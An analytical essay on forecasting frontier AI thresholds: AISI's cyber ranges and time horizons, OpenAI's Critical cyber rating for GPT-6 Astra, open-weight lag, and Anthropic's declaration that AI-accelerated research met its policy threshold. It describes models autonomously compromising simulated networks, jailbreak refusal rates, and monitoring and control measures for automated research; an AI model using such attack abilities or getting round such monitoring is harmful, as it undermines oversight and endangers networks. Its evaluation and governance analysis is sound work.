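An AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to test than its ability to help novices in a biology laboratory. The laboratory tests require volunteers, equipment and many months, whereas a model can attempt a whole attack on a simulated network within a few days and without human participants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 leading AI systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it has published both a trend for cyber tasks and the results of simulated attacks. The results of late 2026 still surprised AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest network, while GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, succeeded in every run it finished.

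### Timed tasks and simulated networks

One of AISI's two measures of cyber ability is a suite of short, self-contained tasks that each test a particular skill. Their difficulty ranges from problems for people with some technical background to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. AISI uses the results to calculate time horizons, as METR does for software, with measured expert times for more than a third of the tasks and estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes.

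A real attack chains many such skills together, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. The model starts with some access and must complete a series of steps. One range, called The Last Ones, represents a small company's network and has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI records how often a model completes the whole range and, as a form of partial credit, how many steps it completes on average.

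### A doubling time that kept shrinking

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. For a threshold three doublings away, the revision cut the expected wait from 24 months to about 14. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

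Other estimates of the doubling time were similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, that applied METR's method with ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

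Then, in April 2026, came two models that far exceeded both of AISI's trends: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The suite had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If its 80% horizon was therefore at least eight hours, the distance from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes was:

log₂(480/16) = 4.9 doublings

That increase took a little over six months. At 4.7 months per doubling, it should have taken 23 months, and at 8 months per doubling, more than three years. Part of the discrepancy arises because the starting point, Sonnet 4.5, was not the best cyber model of its time. But even if the starting horizon had been twice as long, the faster trend would have predicted about 18 months.

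AISI did not replace the 4.7-month figure with a third one. It wrote that the two models' results could be an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and its suite could no longer show which. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite could not measure how far the models' abilities extended beyond that. AISI could calculate a horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without the limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate one.

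AISI had also warned that the fitted curve was neither a prediction nor a law, and that the evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular capability threshold.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The range results in order of publication show how quickly complete successes followed the first one.

| Model | The Last Ones | Harder ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, never complete | |
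| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 steps on average, complete in 3 of 10 runs | Did not complete Cooling Tower |
| GPT-5.5 | Complete in 3 of 10 runs | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Complete in 6 of 10 runs | Completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | Never completed Zero Energy |
| GPT-6 Astra | | Completed Zero Energy in all 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | Completed Zero Energy in all 12 runs |

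AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run of the test range The Last Ones in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment. The improvement from 3 to 6 complete runs out of 10 on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first success on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to chance. It also shows that ability can change between two versions of a model with the same name. A developer that tests only at each new release would miss such a change.

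These early ranges were easy targets because AISI had deliberately built weaknesses into them, nobody was defending them, and models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. In April AISI wrote that ranges without defenses would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models, and it began building harder ones.

The hardest test range is Zero Energy, a company network with many recommended security measures and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

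On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had taken over the network without human help. An unrelated infrastructure problem prevented a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

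The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with them. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, which may have let them skip part of the work. Both models succeeded in every run, but with so few runs, that is compatible with a true success rate of only about 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of this accounts for the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded.

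Time and cost can still distinguish models once their success rates reach 100%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have that score, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### Whether partial progress gave notice

On The Last Ones, the step count did show models getting closer to finishing, while the number of complete runs stayed at zero. AISI described the range in a paper that preceded the Mythos results. With 10 million tokens per run, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The best single run reached step 22.

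But past growth in the step count was a poor predictor of when the next gains would come. An increase of 8.1 steps in 18 months is 0.45 steps a month. With 100 million tokens per run, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, about 60% more than with the smaller budget. If the pace at that budget was also 60% higher, it was about 0.7 steps a month. At that pace, six more steps would have taken more than eight months, but Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps only two months after Opus 4.6.

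Its average also hides how it got there. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in its ten runs:

(220 − 96) / 7 ≈ 18 steps

The seven incomplete runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's 16. The biggest change was that some runs now finished after getting past the point where others stalled. A few hard steps seem to have held models back, and the steps after them were comparatively easy. If so, the number of steps left is a misleading measure of distance. Testers would do better to find where models get stuck and track how often they get past that point.

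The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range with even less warning. Only months earlier, in AISI's paper, the best models had averaged fewer than 1.5 of its seven steps, and no run had got beyond the third.

The Zero Energy range provided no advance public warning, because AISI announced GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and the Astra models' successes at the same time. AISI would have needed to finish the range while the best models still failed. At the pace AISI estimated in February, cyber ability would more than double during five months of construction, so models can be able to complete a range by the day it opens even if it was designed to be just beyond them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." That informal forecast came from people with more test data than almost anyone outside the AI companies, and it underestimated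 how quickly models would improve.

Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, came closer to giving advance warning of the change from Sol to Astra. They include FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated attacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges and completed 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once. It found and exploited serious flaws in several real systems but had clear limitations against hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models.

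| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |

The gain is large on every level except Elite, but it looks more like rapid growth than the jump from never succeeding to always succeeding on Zero Energy. Someone who saw Sol's results in the summer would have known that the model already had part of the ability and that its successor might do much better against hardened networks, but not when. The difficulty labels would have helped little, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Irregular's shorter challenges also left little room to measure improvement, since Sol had solved all 22 medium and hard ones at least once. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22.

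### How computing budgets change the distance

A larger computing budget can improve a result as much as a new model does. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million let Opus 4.6 complete about six more steps on The Last Ones. At the higher limit, Mythos Preview completed about six more than Opus 4.6. An attacker in February could therefore have gained about as much by spending more as by waiting for the next leading model, and a run with 100 million tokens cost only about $85.

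AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that models from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when it raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. Older models had tended to get stuck early, so testers had lost little by stopping them. Over the range AISI studied, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount:

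success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the relation held, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or around 650 million tokens. At AISI's average of $10 for a 50-million-token run, such an attempt would cost about $130.

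Lyptus found a similar effect on time horizons. GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with a larger budget. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus found.

AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens for the trend because models from different years are comparable only under the same conditions. A developer can use a fixed limit to measure how fast ability is growing, but to find out whether a model is near a threshold, it has to test the model with as many tokens as a serious attacker would use. The limit may also make the trend understate this growth, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

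### OpenAI's warnings and ratings

OpenAI's public statements also indicated that its models were getting better at cyberattacks, but not when they would reach a given threshold. In December 2025, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cyberattacks. Its evidence included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a test system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November.

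| Date | OpenAI's position on cyberattack ability | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Any new model could reach High | |
| 5 February 2026 | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 57 |
| 7 August 2026 | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra | 183 |
| Start of September 2026 | Rates Astra Critical | about 25 |

Fifty-seven days is much less than the 142 days between OpenAI's first biology warning and its decision on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had already said in November, in its documentation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that models would probably reach High in the near future. Counted from then, the notice was 78 days. As with biology, the intervals run from a warning to a precaution, since OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High.

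The December statement was useful as a planning assumption. A company that expects every new model to cross a threshold has to prepare safeguards for each release, so it doesn't need to know which model will actually cross it. But outsiders could not have scored the statement as a forecast, because it would have remained defensible even if the next five models had stayed below High.

The public had less notice of the Critical level. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, after a few days of tests on the then-unreleased Astra. It had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, like its other recent models, only High. The step from High to Critical had taken six months.

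OpenAI responded with stricter security, including isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also delayed the release, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. The tests came early enough to protect the public release but not internal use, because Astra already existed when OpenAI discovered that it needed stronger controls. A safety margin for internal use would have had to trigger those controls earlier, perhaps when Sol first exploited serious flaws in real systems.

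The Critical rating has better support than the biological precautions of 2025 did. AISI published its Zero Energy results 116 days after the August announcement and said they were consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. One version of the threshold requires a model to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, which is close to what Zero Energy tests. But Zero Energy is a single simulated network without defenders, so both models' results on it are weaker evidence about the other version of the threshold, which involves many real critical systems. GPT-6 Astra's failure on Irregular's Elite challenges also leaves some doubt about the rating.

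### The time until an ability spreads

Once a developer has put safeguards on a dangerous model, it also matters how soon someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors it, and its developer can't withdraw it later.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag between open-weight and closed models in July 2026 by finding the closed model that each leading open-weight model matched and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, which put it four months behind. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which put it almost seven months behind. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January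 and September 2025. It considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimated the lag using Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks instead. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range. The two estimates come from different tests and models, so they don't show that the lag has grown since July.

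OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months, one might have similar abilities by March or April 2027, or as early as January by AISI's range of four to seven months. Unlike OpenAI's warnings, this forecast can be checked. But it assumes that open-weight developers can match a sudden jump as quickly as they have matched gradual progress, and AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not show whether they would match that spring's jumps.

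A lag measured in months is also imprecise around such a jump. Six to seven months before mid-October is roughly mid-March to mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with the frontier as it stood before or after one of the largest increases AISI had seen. A defender would need to test the model itself to find out.

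Some misuse can come sooner, because safeguards on closed models are imperfect. Before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lag is therefore closer to an upper limit on the time defenders have, unless open-weight progress slows. During that time, defenders can use models that attackers don't yet have to find and fix weaknesses. Three days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of Sol with fewer restrictions.

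## Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026: leading indicators and a decision made on a forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic declared one of its capability thresholds met because of what it expected from future models, whereas OpenAI rated Astra Critical after testing a model it had already trained. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that automates research or greatly speeds it up. Anthropic applies it to AI research for now, partly because faster progress there could very quickly lead to every other dangerous ability on its list.

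### A threshold on the pace of progress

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
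- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year:

3 (more computation) × 3 (better algorithms) = 9

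Two such years in a row multiply effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is about 81-fold growth a year. Doubling the annual growth factor from 9 to 18 would raise the pace to only 1.3 times normal (log 18 / log 9). Effective compute doubles every 3.8 months at 9-fold annual growth and every 1.9 months at 81-fold.

The condition about causes is needed because progress can speed up for other reasons, as Epoch AI's capability index did when reasoning models arrived.

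### Why a rate takes longer to measure

A single good test can show whether a model is above or below a level of ability. To measure a rate, a developer needs at least two models, released far enough apart for the difference between their scores to exceed the errors in both. If each score has a random error e, and the models are T years apart:

error in the rate = √2 × e / T

Suppose scores on a capability index normally rise by 15 points a year and each score has an error of 3 points. If the rate is estimated from two models released three months apart, its error is 17 points a year, which is larger than the 15-point difference between the normal pace and a doubled one. If the models are a year apart, the error is about 4 points a year. Testing more models in between reduces the error, but the developer still has to wait. For a threshold set at a capability level, the same 3-point error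 equals only about ten weeks of progress at the normal pace.

The measured rate is also about six months out of date, because a line fitted to the past 12 months gives the average pace over that period. To forecast when the pace will have doubled, a developer has to know how quickly it is rising, and there is even less data on that.

Anthropic therefore has good reason to look for leading indicators, such as how much its researchers rely on AI and how much faster they work. These should change before the next models' scores do.

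### What the leading indicators showed

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a survey of staff. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answers that were too coarse, and framed the questions badly. It had also counted one missing answer as a no. Earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

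METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and asked for more leading indicators. Much of the other evidence was not public; METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

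In METR's survey of technical staff, the estimated benefit of AI depended heavily on the question. METR (2026) reported in May that the median participant felt three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. This may be because people use AI for extra work that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. METR considers the answers about value more informative, but gives tentative reasons to doubt those too.

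Anthropic's staff reported larger gains, about fourfold, with its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this claim as very unlikely to be literally true. It would mean that AI help was worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

Counts of code are more objective than surveys of opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

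Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon study, used standard economic models to estimate the effect of the eightfold increase on research. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the coding agents alone would make researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa says that this is a personal opinion and that others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality and concision is the weak point, because AI can easily write long code.

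Other internal measures also rose quickly. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

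The share of work that AI leads rose too. According to Globaia, Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated every month how much of each task Claude did. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general request and a person approves the result.

| Month in 2026 | Share of work that Claude led |
|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
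| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

Claude also made these ratings, which is a weakness, but they matched staff members' ratings exactly in 59% of cases and came within one level in 97%. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. None of the work was fully automated in August.

This index is probably the best of the public leading indicators, because Anthropic repeats it every month and it covers research and engineering tasks beyond coding. But nobody knows what share of AI-led work corresponds to a doubled pace of progress. Claude could lead most tasks without doubling the pace if people still decide which experiments to run and a shortage of computing power still delays those experiments.

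### "Less than a factor of 2"

In its August report, Anthropic gave its first estimate of the acceleration that could be compared directly with the threshold. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold for automated AI research among recent changes to the policy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software.

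The report covered models up to 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the report's conclusion that leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that its models had become a key reason the faster trends were continuing.

METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also considered an overall factor above 2 "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

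In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold growth a year (9^1.97), compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No available method can distinguish these two rates. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but a reader would naturally have imagined a wider gap. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

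Tests of single models did little to settle the question. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its ability, but judged the model "roughly on-trend". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model's contribution to research speed as "in line with current trends". But if the gains from one model to the next are growing, a new model can be on trend while the pace of progress doubles, so for this threshold a developer also has to report how steep the trend is.

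### METR's assessment in November

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

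METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is a lagging indicator. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break and one after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 since:

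29 / 15 ≈ 1.9

The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. As the error formula would suggest, a year of data was therefore not enough to determine whether the index had passed a factor of 2.

The estimated factor also rose as newer models entered the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published about six weeks before METR's result, and at about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR got 1.9 mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Someone who had scores only for public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

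Different analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The most important alternative includes other companies' models and gives 1.4. METR leaves two explanations open. Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025, in which case part of its acceleration was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic had, in which case those models looked stronger than they were and 1.4 is too low.

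The threshold also depends on the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8). This is enough to meet the policy's condition, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration.

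It is harder to judge whether the trend will lead to greater acceleration. METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. The data would fit either a self-reinforcing loop or a single jump to a faster pace. The newsletter Scheme, in a response to METR's report, argues that one larger training run could have caused such a jump. In that case, the policy's third condition would not be met, even if the pace had doubled.

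The public can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's judgment is still worth a lot, because it saw the data, takes no money for such work, and had criticized Anthropic's earlier reports. But readers cannot tell from the published evidence whether the factor is nearer 1.4 or 2.

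Outside forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In August, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of a pace as fast as METR's estimate below 4%. These forecasters had Anthropic's figures on code and productivity but had good reasons to distrust those figures.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

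In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

First, researchers improve algorithms, but models also improve because companies train them with more computation. If only the algorithms advance faster, they have to make up for the part that doesn't. Let a be the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms, and s the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up:

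pace of progress = (1 − a) + a × s

The pace reaches 2 when s equals 1 + 1/a. This makes s 3 if algorithms normally provide half of the progress, as in the policy's example, and 2.5 if they provide two thirds. Cotra estimates s at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computation for experiments matter about equally. If L is the factor by which research labor increases, and computation for experiments stays on its old path:

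s = √L, so L = s²

With s between 2 and 3, researchers must do 4 to 9 times as much work.

Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain from AI has to keep growing to sustain a doubled pace for several months. Cotra estimates that the gain needed by November is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. A tenfold gain means everyone works ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many people because large teams lose time to coordination.

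The second step matters most. If labor had a third of the weight and experiments two thirds, L would be s³, or 8 to 27, but it would be about 3 to 5 if labor had two thirds. With METR's alternative speed-up factor of 1.4, the first two steps give only about a threefold increase in labor.

The first two steps also work in reverse, converting the leading indicators into a pace of progress. The table assumes that algorithms provide between half and two thirds of normal progress.

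| Increase in research labor | Basis | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Kwa's lower bound, from lines of code | 1.2 to 1.3 times normal |
| 4 times | Staff reports on Mythos | 1.5 to 1.7 times normal |
| 12 times | Informal staff reports in November | 2.2 to 2.6 times normal |

Cotra points out that the latest staff reports, of about 12 times, agree surprisingly well with the tenfold estimate. The agreement is encouraging but is weak support for either number, because the tenfold figure could easily be half or twice as large, and METR had found in February that Anthropic's surveys provided little information. Someone who took the earlier staff reports at face value would have expected a pace well above normal but less than double. That forecast would have been closer to METR's result than Greenblatt's was, although the staff reports had looked less trustworthy.

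### Eight days from a warning to a decision

Anthropic announced its decision in the filings for its public share sale, where US law requires a company to describe the main risks to investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion in total. Zinner compared successive versions of the filings' passage on AI research.

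| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might recognize a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice such an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is "uncertain" |
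| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The public therefore had eight days' notice. OpenAI gave more warning before its decisions on the High level, with 57 days for cyberattacks and 142 for biology. Anthropic had known since the summer that it was close, because its private estimate was already just below 2.

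*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. METR was then a month into its assessment. Cotra concluded from METR's report on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic reached a narrower conclusion, since it based its decision on expectations and explicitly not on observations of current models.

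The decision is compatible with the system card, which concerns only one model. METR (2026) also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. The acceleration route concerns the pace across several models, so Anthropic can meet it while every model still depends on human researchers. METR made these observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Anthropic probably had better evidence about the trend for some time before the public could use the model.

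Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' behavior, better internal searches for ways around its safeguards, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for suspicious activity. The system addresses the risk, described in Anthropic's filing, that automated research could become too hard for people to understand and control. The policy includes security that could withstand the strongest states only in its recommendations for the whole industry. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision and promised further reports.

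### Acting on a forecast that others cannot check

Including expectations in the threshold makes sense because a rate takes time to measure. Suppose the pace doubles and Anthropic waits for a year of scores to confirm it. By then its models have made two years of normal progress, and in the policy's example effective compute has grown 81-fold instead of 9-fold. Unprecedented security takes a long time to build, so the work would start late and might finish much later. Anthropic has admitted that it missed an acceleration before, so missing another is a real concern.

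In November, after a year of data, the estimate still ranged from 1.5 to 2.8. A developer that requires proof, acting only when the low end passes the threshold, would still have been waiting, while one that acts as soon as the high end passes it would already have started. Anthropic also takes expectations into account, so it can act even earlier, which gives it a safety margin measured in time.

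Starting the planned measures too early would also do fairly little harm. Better logs and stronger security would be useful even if the pace turned out to be 1.4 times normal. If the threshold required a long pause, a false alarm would do much more harm, and Anthropic would need stronger evidence to justify acting on a forecast.

The objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can judge the forecast. As Zinner points out, Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of future models' results, but Anthropic had them redacted. The November filing gives readers only the conclusion, whereas an outside evaluator could at least examine the data behind the August estimate.

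The wording of the policy makes this worse, because "expect" has no time limit. A company that believes AI will one day automate research could have declared the threshold met years ago, or could delay the declaration by calling the same belief too uncertain. It is also unclear whether the company's interests favor declaring or delaying. A faster pace is a risk to disclose, but investors may also see it as a reason to buy shares.

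Anthropic could answer much of this without helping its competitors. Before each major release, it could give METR a sealed forecast of the new model's score on the internal index, with a range, and let METR publish the forecast and the actual score after the release. By then the score should reveal much less about how to build the model. After three or four releases, outsiders would know whether Anthropic's forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The policy could also replace "expect" with a stated probability and period, such as a better than even chance of a doubled pace within six months.

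Some forecast will be necessary anyway, because the alternatives are getting weaker. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved, so later estimates of the pace may be even less certain than October's estimate of 1.9.
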